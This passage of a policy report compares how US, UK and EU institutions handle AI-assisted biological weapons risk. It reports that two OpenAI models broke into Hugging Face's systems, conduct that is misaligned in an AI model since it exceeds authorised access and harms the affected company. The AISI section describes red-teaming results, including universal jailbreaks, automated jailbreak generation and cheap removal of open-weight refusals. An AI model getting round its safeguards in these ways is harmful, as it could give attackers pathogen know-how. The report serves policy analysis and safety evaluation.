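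Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has got further with his bill to put CAISI into law, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. The biotechnology commission's $3 billion a year would be 150 times the amount in the bill. The two sums pay for very different things, but the gap gives some idea of how much more people in Congress will ask for when the purpose is industrial growth.

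Recent incidents have drawn lawmakers towards other dangers. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill, in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

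| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (2023) | Eshoo, Crenshaw | Make the health department assess the risk | Expired |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) | Eshoo, Markey | Require DNA suppliers to screen orders | Expired |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (2023) | Hickenlooper, Budd | Update official screening guidance | Expired |
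| BIOSECURE Act (2024) | Wenstrup and others | Bar federal purchases from certain foreign-linked biotechnology firms | Expired, but similar limits are now law |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (2024, 2025) | Caraveo, then Salinas, with McCormick | Have NIST develop screening standards | Reached committee markup twice, no floor vote |
| Strategy for AI threats to public health (2025) | Budd, Markey | Make the health department write a strategy | Pending |
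| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require tests by the Energy Department before release | Pending |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (2026) | Cotton, Klobuchar | Require screening of all DNA orders | Pending |
| Engineering Biology Readiness Act (2026) | Kaine, Budd | Require an analysis of risks | Pending |
| Bill to put CAISI into law (2026) | Obernolte | Authorise $20 million a year | Passed by committee |

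### What became law

Of the ten proposals in the table, only the restriction on Chinese biotechnology firms has become law in some form. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that a defense authorization act now limits federal purchases from named Chinese companies. Of the first 21 entries in their appendix's list of biosecurity and pandemic bills, seven reached a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to advance it. Only two got a floor vote, and neither was about the misuse of AI. One was the BIOSECURE Act, and the other would have required Senate approval for any pandemic agreement with the World Health Organization.

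The failure of all 21 bills is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because Congress enacts only about 2% of the bills its members introduce. At that rate, one would expect about 0.4 of 21 bills to pass, so it is not surprising that none did. The count also misses proposals that become law inside larger bills, as the limits on Chinese firms did.

That route probably explains much of the difference. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and a ban on government purchases fits easily into one. Rules for private DNA suppliers or AI companies belong to other committees. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the Kaine–Budd bill to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, while the House has held its hearings in two committees of its own. Mehta and Hopkins blame such jurisdictional conflicts, along with partisanship and a general decline in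 the number of laws Congress passes. Congress has the same ownership problem as the executive branch, and having more committees responsible for parts of biology has not made it easier to solve.

Obernolte's CAISI bill passed its committee unanimously. He is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger draft that would both put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could improve the CAISI proposal's chances of passing, or it could make its passage depend on a much more divisive measure.

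Some lawmakers may doubt that the danger is serious enough yet. The Congressional Research Service tells Congress that a biological design from an AI model may not work, and that someone would still have to make and test it. It lists leaving the matter to the executive branch as one of Congress's options. The new screening policy makes that option more attractive, although a later president could revise the policy.

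Members of Congress are still making new proposals out of concern about China. In September 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to have the government's cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology companies and genetic data (Starks 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*). The biotechnology commission had recommended something similar. In October Representative Sheri Biggs introduced three bills on China's dual-use technology (Bergeson 2026, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*).

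Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a screening law early in the next Congress. The 2027 defense act could be a quicker route. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

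## How the United Kingdom built new institutions for the risk

The British Parliament has not passed a law specifically on AI biological risk either, but Britain relied less on legislation. A prime minister can set up a team inside the government without an act of Parliament. Between 2023 and 2026, British governments created an institute to test AI models, a centre in MI5 to assess threats from AI, and a laboratory to use AI for biosecurity.

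### From one AI researcher to a hundred staff

In June 2023 the government published a new Biological Security Strategy. Like the 2018 strategy it replaced, it covered natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, with plans to understand, prevent, detect and respond to them. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, led this work.

The government gave the job of testing AI models to a separate team. Ministers had announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, at first largely to help Britain develop its own models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce and turned mainly to studying the dangers of the most capable models. Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technology department had just one AI researcher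 when he arrived.

In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which he launched at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Two years later it had about 100 employees, who had come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

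The newspaper put the government's backing for the institute at £360 million, or about $480 million, while CAISI, its American counterpart, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, but even spread over ten, it would give the institute nearly five times as much a year as CAISI. Britain, which has the smaller biodefense apparatus, therefore gave its AI testers much more money. This counts slightly against the prediction that prominence would follow readiness.

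### Who made biology a priority

The public record suggests that the prime minister's circle and the intelligence agencies took up the risk. The advisory board of Ian Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity. In October 2023 Sunak published an analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned in a speech that month that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The AI Safety Institute published a list of the risks it would measure in February 2024, and its first public tests, two months later, covered chemistry and biology.

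No biodefense agency seems to have led this work. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, the departments responsible for dealing with the threat of biological attack, did not publicly take charge of it. This counts against the prediction that existing biodefense bodies would move first. These bodies may still have advised in secret, and the intelligence agencies' assessment would have been an obvious place to do so.

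In February 2025 the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on serious security risks and would not deal with freedom of speech. The new name changed the institute's image more than its work. AISI had already been testing models for biological risk under the old name, and it has continued to study subjects that few people would consider security issues, such as emotional reliance on chatbots and AI's effect on workers' productivity. The renaming is better evidence of which risks ministers wanted the public to notice than of biology becoming a higher priority inside the institute.

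When AISI was renamed, ministers also announced that it would work with Dstl, the defence laboratory at Porton Down, to assess the risks of advanced AI. It is hard to tell from outside how much Dstl has contributed, though its most visible role came in October 2026, when it became one of three agencies in the National AI Biosecurity Initiative. GCHQ's influence is easier to see. Its director has a seat on AISI's advisory board, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in 2026, was formerly a senior AI officer at GCHQ. Britain's security establishment therefore did help to build the institute, but the agency most openly involved was GCHQ, which specialises in codes and computers rather than biology.

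### How the chemical and biological team works

AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and specialists in weapons policy. It planned to expand its research greatly over the following year, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026). The advertisement gives no headcount or budget for the team. It lists experience at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the UK Health Security Agency, or an AI or biotechnology company as an advantage, not a requirement.

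The advertised post pays up to £145,000 and sits outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a special allowance adds £70,395. An older agency on normal pay scales would probably have struggled to hire the same people. The New York Times reported that, even with the allowance, many of AISI's staff gave up far larger offers from AI companies.

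Companies let AISI test some of their models before release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to it for safety testing. But AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, so they mostly have to judge a model by what it does.

The team uses several kinds of test:

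- Question sets measure what a model knows. Software marks the answers.
- Long-form tasks ask a model to apply its knowledge, for example by writing a plan for a laboratory experiment.
- Agent tasks give a model tools, such as web search, and leave it to complete several steps by itself.
- Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.
- Red-teaming means that experts play the part of attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards.

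In its first published exercise, in April 2024, AISI tested models that were already publicly available. It found that they could supply some knowledge with both good and harmful uses but performed poorly in other areas, and that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards. Hogarth described the main worry at the time as something like a more advanced, uncensored search engine. He expected a different kind of danger once AI agents could carry out long tasks for an attacker. Companies have long since replaced the models AISI tested, so the exercise is now useful mainly as a starting point.

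### Better scores than the experts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had mostly shared its findings within the government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Test | Human experts' score | First model to beat the experts | Best models in 2025 |
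|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% higher (about 61%) |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Ahead of the experts |
| Advice on biology experiments that go wrong | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher (about 83%) |
| Advice based on photographs, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Second quarter of 2025 | Ahead on two of the three tasks |

The percentages in brackets convert AISI's relative scores into absolute ones. In biology, the best model scored 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or about 61% (1.6 × 38%). It still lost nearly two-fifths of the marks on a hard test.

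The experts may also have been easier to beat than "PhD-level" suggests. AISI drew its human baseline from people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, and it counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent. Someone who works in policy might do poorly on questions about laboratory technique.

The results on troubleshooting experiments are more worrying than those on general knowledge, because they bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. AISI's tests with photographs include the kind of question a novice would ask in the laboratory, such as how to read a piece of equipment or tell whether a sample is contaminated. Until shortly before the overview appeared, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have.

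AISI also asked models with access to online tools to help design plasmids, small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models became good at finding the necessary sequences in databases, even when the instructions did not name them. But they still struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless suggested that such help might cut the work from weeks to days. That could be true for a biologist who can correct the errors, but a novice might not notice them.

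### What non-experts could do with a model

In the study most directly relevant to fears of AI-assisted terrorism, AISI asked two groups of non-experts to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. One group used leading AI models and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for the group using AI models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

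It is tempting to read this as "almost five times likelier", but odds are not the same as probability:

*odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure*

How much more likely the model made success depends on how many people succeeded without it. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives 0.52, which corresponds to a success rate of 34%, so people with a model would be 3.4 times as likely to succeed. If 40% of the internet group had succeeded, the same calculation gives 76% for the group with a model, which is only 1.9 times as likely. People with a model would be almost five times as likely to succeed only if hardly anyone succeeded without one.

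The finding is still important. Its confidence interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The early studies by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit, but models had improved a great deal since then. The studies also set different tasks.

AISI scores written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It had some protocols written by AI models tested in a laboratory, and they proved workable. This shows that the scores reflect to some extent what works in practice, but it does not show that the non-experts in the study could have followed their own protocols.

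AISI also has some evidence on that question from its internal studies. Novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not prove that the model helped, because a determined person might both ask more questions and work more carefully. AISI planned to publish more of this research, which would be more informative than another set of exam scores, particularly if it included how novices did without a model.

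### How long it takes to break the safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some use a second system to block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Some safeguards did become much harder to break. AISI compared two models that companies released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break the second's:

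*7 hours ÷ 10 minutes = 420 ÷ 10 = 42*

AISI rounds this to a 40-fold increase. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its own expert did.

This comparison covers only two models, and the attack on the first used a weakness that was already public, while the attack on the second required the expert to invent something new. Not every company improved, and AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It also found that biological misuse was usually among the best-defended subjects. The measure counts only whether a model complied, and its answer to a forbidden question may be wrong or unusable by a novice.

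Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May New York Times reporters watched four AISI experts use a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts, until it gave them instructions for making a biological weapon. Someone still has to write such a program, but can then reuse it with little extra effort.

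AISI tells companies about the flaws it finds so they can fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies strengthen their systems in response. This is probably AISI's most direct effect on the risk. These fixes do little for open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any extra monitoring.

### Testing biological AI models

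Most of AISI's published biological results concern general-purpose language models. In 2026 it began to focus more on biological AI models. It advertised for a new researcher to study what such models can do, whether their designs work in real experiments, and whether safeguards could limit the dangerous ones.

On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published two studies of possible safeguards. One examined open-weight protein models whose developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did. AISI found that this filtering weakened the models' dangerous abilities while largely sparing the useful ones. But the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, so someone with the missing data and the skill to use it might restore the dangerous abilities. Filtering would still stop less capable people,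 who are the main concern in most discussions of AI-assisted terrorism.

The other study tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers keep a powerful tool private, or share it only with approved researchers, but still publish a paper about how it works. If an agent can recreate the tool from the paper, restricting access to the original achieves much less. Developers might then have to consider leaving details out of their papers, which would also make it harder for other scientists to check their work.

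AISI published much more about cybersecurity than biology in 2026, probably partly because new models' hacking abilities had alarmed governments that year. Its blog lists 41 posts for the year up to 26 October. Ten have "cyber" in their titles, counting one on cybercrime, and only these two studies have "biological". But AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, so this count probably understates how much biological work it does.

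### MI5's new centre and its chief's warning

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in his annual speech that the service had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Constantin reported that its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and to give ministers one agreed assessment rather than a separate one from each department. MI5 already had two such centres, one for terrorism and one for threats from foreign states, so the new centre fits the prediction that governments would handle AI with existing forms of organisation. But it deals with all threats from AI, and none of the three outside bodies that supply its experts specialises in biology.

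McCallum's greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said this had not yet happened. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI for more ordinary purposes, such as improving their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

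His emphasis may have changed since the year before. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in October 2025 he warned that AI systems acting without human control could one day threaten security. He also described how terrorists used AI for propaganda and reconnaissance, and how states used it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. If biological weapons did become a higher priority for him, by then he could draw on AISI's results on non-experts and viruses, as well as any secret intelligence MI5 had.

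Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, thought well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. She told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not replace it. In her view, an attacker needs more than information, and know-how, materials, equipment and delivery are still large obstacles.

AISI's results only partly support her argument. Models helped people with little expertise write better protocols, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only amplifies existing knowledge. But writing a protocol requires no materials, equipment or means of delivery, so the result is weak evidence about most of the obstacles on her list. A model that makes mistakes in plasmid design is also more useful to someone who can recognise them, which is consistent with her argument.

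The disagreement matters for how Britain divides the work. If the danger comes mainly from lone terrorists with chatbots, MI5 and AISI are the natural bodies to handle it. If it comes mainly from states and well-funded groups, the government needs to know more about foreign laboratories and weapons programmes, which is closer to the work of Dstl and the foreign intelligence service, MI6. The government would then also learn less from testing novices than from testing how much faster a trained team can work with AI. AISI seems to have recognised this, since it planned to study how models affect the success of people with different levels of skill.

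### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Eleven days after McCallum's speech, the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million of public money. OpenAI has also promised it £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops biological AI models, will work with the lab.

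The companies' share makes the lab look better funded than it is, because the credits can only be used to run the companies' own models. The lab has £100 million for everything else, including virologists' salaries and freezers, unless philanthropists also contribute, as the government hopes.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office wants it to attract technical talent as AISI has done, and to work as fast as an AI company. Ministers created another new body, with the older agencies as partners, rather than give the £100 million to Dstl or the UK Health Security Agency, both of which have laboratories and experienced staff.

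Its first tasks, however, are the traditional ones of detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would be useful in any outbreak, whether or not AI played a part, but neither would stop a model from helping an attacker. The government's largest new investment in AI and biology therefore starts with using AI for defence, while testing models for dangerous abilities remains AISI's job.

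The government gave a new lab a familiar job, which fits the legibility explanation. Detecting threats and responding to them were already aims of the 2018 strategy, and agencies such as Public Health England had worked on them for years. There may be a simpler reason for the choice, though. Ministers can promise voters new medicines, but it is hard to show anyone that prevention has worked.

### Few binding duties for developers

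AISI has no regulatory power, although Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI can test a model before release only if the company agrees, and it cannot force the company to delay the release or fix a weakness.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is also voluntary in Britain. Guidance from October 2024 recommends that suppliers screen their customers and orders, and the government has said it could make this compulsory later, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Britain is behind the United States on this, because the new US policy at least binds researchers with federal life-sciences funding.

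An older law makes it a crime in Britain to make a biological weapon, with or without AI. But neither that law nor the rules for pathogen laboratories require the developer of a general-purpose model to assess whether the model could help an attacker.

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office was considering legal changes at the time, such as a way to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but they did not specifically address biological misuse.

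On 5 December 2026, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and called on developers to allow outside testing of their systems, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026). Sunak had founded an institute to do that testing three years earlier, but it still needed companies' permission.

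## Why EU law treats weapons risk as product safety

Unlike AISI, the European Commission can order a company to provide access to an AI model for testing and fine the company if it refuses. This power comes from a product safety law because the EU's treaties give it little say over national security.

### What the treaties allow

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU therefore could not copy President Biden's 2023 order, which required security agencies to assess AI-assisted weapons. The EU has no comparable agencies and cannot give orders to its members' agencies.

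The EU can regulate trade, however. The AI Act's preamble bases the law on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 covers personal data. Article 114 lets EU lawmakers replace differing national rules with common ones, so that companies can sell the same product everywhere in the EU. But in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising based on this power, partly because forbidding posters and cinema advertisements did nothing to help trade. A law about AI and biological weapons that had no link to the market might fail for the same reason. Article 114 also tells the Commission to aim for a high level of health and safety in the laws it proposes, so a market law can deal with dangerous products.

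Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act would not apply to an AI system that a defence laboratory commissioned only to study enemy weapons, but it would apply if the developer sold the same system to police forces.

The exclusion may be wider than the treaties require. The Commission's first draft excluded only military systems, and the member governments wanted national security excluded too. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the final wording conflicts with a 2020 Court of Justice ruling, which held that the national-security exception covers only what governments do themselves. Under that ruling, EU law still applies when a government imposes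 duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. If she is right, the treaties explain only part of the exclusion, and the rest was a political choice.

The EU is allowed to protect "public security", which is hard to separate from national security. The Court counts terrorism as a threat to national security, but EU law also describes public security in terms that include the survival of the population. The Court treats national-security threats as more serious and more specific than general risks to public security. A chatbot that might one day help an unknown terrorist looks like a general risk, which the EU can regulate, but a known group using a chatbot to grow anthrax is a specific threat, which the EU must mostly leave to national governments.

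### Biological weapons as a systemic risk

The AI Act covers the risk of biological weapons through its category of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the many products that other companies build on it.

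Biological uplift easily fits the wording on health and public security, but it fits the rest less well. If an older model gives a novice the same help, the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced models. The wording on the value chain suits a defect that spreads through thousands of products better than an attack by one person, although a model that offers dangerous help to millions of users probably qualifies.

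The Act's articles never mention biological weapons. They appear only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a law and guide the courts but create no duties. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, recital 110 refers to CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing or using weapons. CBRN is one of eight groups of risk in that passage, so by the counting rule applied earlier to the Code of Practice, its share is:

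*1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%*

This is half its share in the code. The share in the recital would be even lower if the count included the broader harms at the start, such as major accidents.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

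Most biological AI models fall outside these rules. Training Evo 2, the genetic model, took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22% of the threshold. Even a much larger version might not be covered, because the rules apply only to general-purpose models. To identify these, the European Commission looks for training that used more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 meets the first condition but not the second, because it generates DNA sequences. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only general-purpose ones. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but the EU has not.

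Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A company that does not follow the Code of Practice must show by other means that it meets these duties.

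When EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent but added nothing on weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers any system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards, even if its developer never intended this. Lawmakers could have banned systems that help people make biological weapons on the same terms. Their decision not to is slight evidence that weapons were a lower priority. But the amendment was mainly meant to simplify and delay existing rules, and lawmakers considered "nudification" apps an urgent problem.

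### Where the wording came from

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or border control, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The risk that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon did not fit this scheme, because that is not a chatbot's intended use. The member governments began drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament proposed its own afterwards. Neither the governments' position of December 2022 nor the Parliament's of June 2023 seems to have singled out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

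The two sides reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the law in June 2024, according to the timeline in Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). The CBRN wording therefore probably entered the text during or just after the final negotiations.

Recital 110 attributes its list of risks to "international approaches". The most likely source is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies published on 30 October 2023. The code lists nearly the same risks in the same order, ending with a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The G7's list closely resembles one in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The EU takes part in the G7, so its officials had accepted this language before the AI Act negotiations ended. The negotiators met in private, and it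 is unclear who proposed copying it into the Act.

The EU's specialists, such as Europol's CBRN team, played no visible part in this history. That counts against the prediction that existing biodefense bodies would move first. These specialists may have advised informally, but the wording seems to have come from Washington through the G7.

### A model that helps novices

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold. Before release, the company runs a trial in which novices with the chatbot make much better plans for producing a pathogen than novices with only the internet.

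The company should already have told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, that the chatbot exists. Article 52 gives companies at most two weeks to do so after a model crosses the threshold, or after they learn that it will.

The law treats the trial result as less urgent. The duty to report "serious incidents" covers events that have led to harm, such as a death, and a worrying test has harmed nobody. The company must document the result and reduce the risk. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also explain in a report on the model why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, as CSET (2025) describes. A company that has not signed might keep the result in its files until the AI Office asks for it. Article 55 does not require anyone to tell the police, a health ministry or an intelligence service. Incident reports can also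 go to national authorities, but only to those that supervise AI.

Once the AI Office learns of the result, the Commission can request documents (Article 91), test the model (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds a power to act in emergencies.

| What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
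|---|---|
| Demand the trial results and other documents | When it needs them to check that the company is obeying the Act |
| Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Request better safeguards | When its own tests raise serious and substantiated concern |
| Request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When this is necessary and appropriate |
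| Keep the model off the market as an emergency measure | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act |
| Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When it breaks the Act or refuses any of the requests above, deliberately or through negligence |

To test a model, the Commission can ask for its weights, its source code and all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off the logs that record what the evaluators do. This could be especially useful in biology, where the evaluators' questions might reveal which weapons officials are worried about.

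The Commission's powers also have gaps. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a company skipped its biological tests, the Commission could fine it or test the model itself, but could not use this clause to order the missing tests. The Commission can use its emergency power only when there is an apparent breach of the Act. A company that found the danger, documented it and took reasonable precautions might not have committed a breach, even if its model was still dangerous. A company might also challenge the emergency power in court, because it is in the Commission's own regulation and not in the Act.

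Timing could cause a larger dispute. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The company in this example could argue that the Act does not apply because its chatbot is not yet on the market. Its argument would be stronger if it decided never to sell the model in Europe, although someone could still steal and misuse the model.

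The AI Office can get a dangerous product changed or removed, but it cannot search a laboratory, intercept messages or arrest anyone. If a user had already asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen, national police and security services would have to identify the user and find out whether they were serious. They would also have to judge whether the model could help a hostile state, since this depends on what that state's scientists already know.

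### Strong powers and little intelligence

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, considers the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI. CAISI and AISI have no such powers. Christoph estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet. The €15 million alternative is larger only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

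The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

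The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), compared with about 100 at AISI. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but he warns that few people are qualified to test the leading models. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with an AI company in the previous 12 months, which could make some of the best harder to appoint.

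More money could fix the Commission's shortage of staff, but it would not give the Commission access to member states' intelligence. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it believes that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Commission therefore cannot require the French government to share a threat assessment, although it can demand a model's weights from OpenAI.

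An incident in July 2026 showed how much the EU depends on companies for information. Two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The AI Office later sent formal requests to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a separate incident, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Neither incident involved biology, so the Commission has yet to show publicly how it would use its powers against AI biological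 risk.

The lack of secret intelligence is less of a problem for assessing the danger from amateurs than the danger from states, because officials can measure how much a chatbot helps novices without knowing anything secret about terrorists.

A recall also works less well against a weapon than against a faulty appliance. Removing a model from the European market does not stop someone elsewhere from using it to start an outbreak that reaches Europe, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models for different places to avoid the EU's rules, because training is expensive. A safeguard that a company adds to comply with those rules could therefore protect people everywhere.

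The EU's approach is evidence against the prediction that governments would handle AI biological risk with tools from biodefense, because it relies on safety duties for software companies. The tool was familiar, since the EU had regulated product safety for decades, but it came from market regulation. The legibility explanation could account for this if it were broadened to include tools from any existing institution, but it would then be much harder to disprove.

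### The proposed Biotech Act

The Commission used market law again in December 2025, when it proposed a European Biotech Act. The bill mainly aims to make the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It also contains biosecurity rules, which the Commission says would prevent misuse and "set a level playing field". If one country made DNA suppliers screen their orders and its neighbour did not, suppliers that screened could lose customers to those that didn't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage.

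An annex to the bill lists "biotechnology products of concern", including certain synthetic DNA sequences. According to *EU Biotech Act*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, companies would have to screen orders, keep records and report to the authorities. These rules could partly make up for the AI Act's weakness on biological AI models, because screening works whichever model produced the design. They would also go further than the American funding conditions or the voluntary British guidance.

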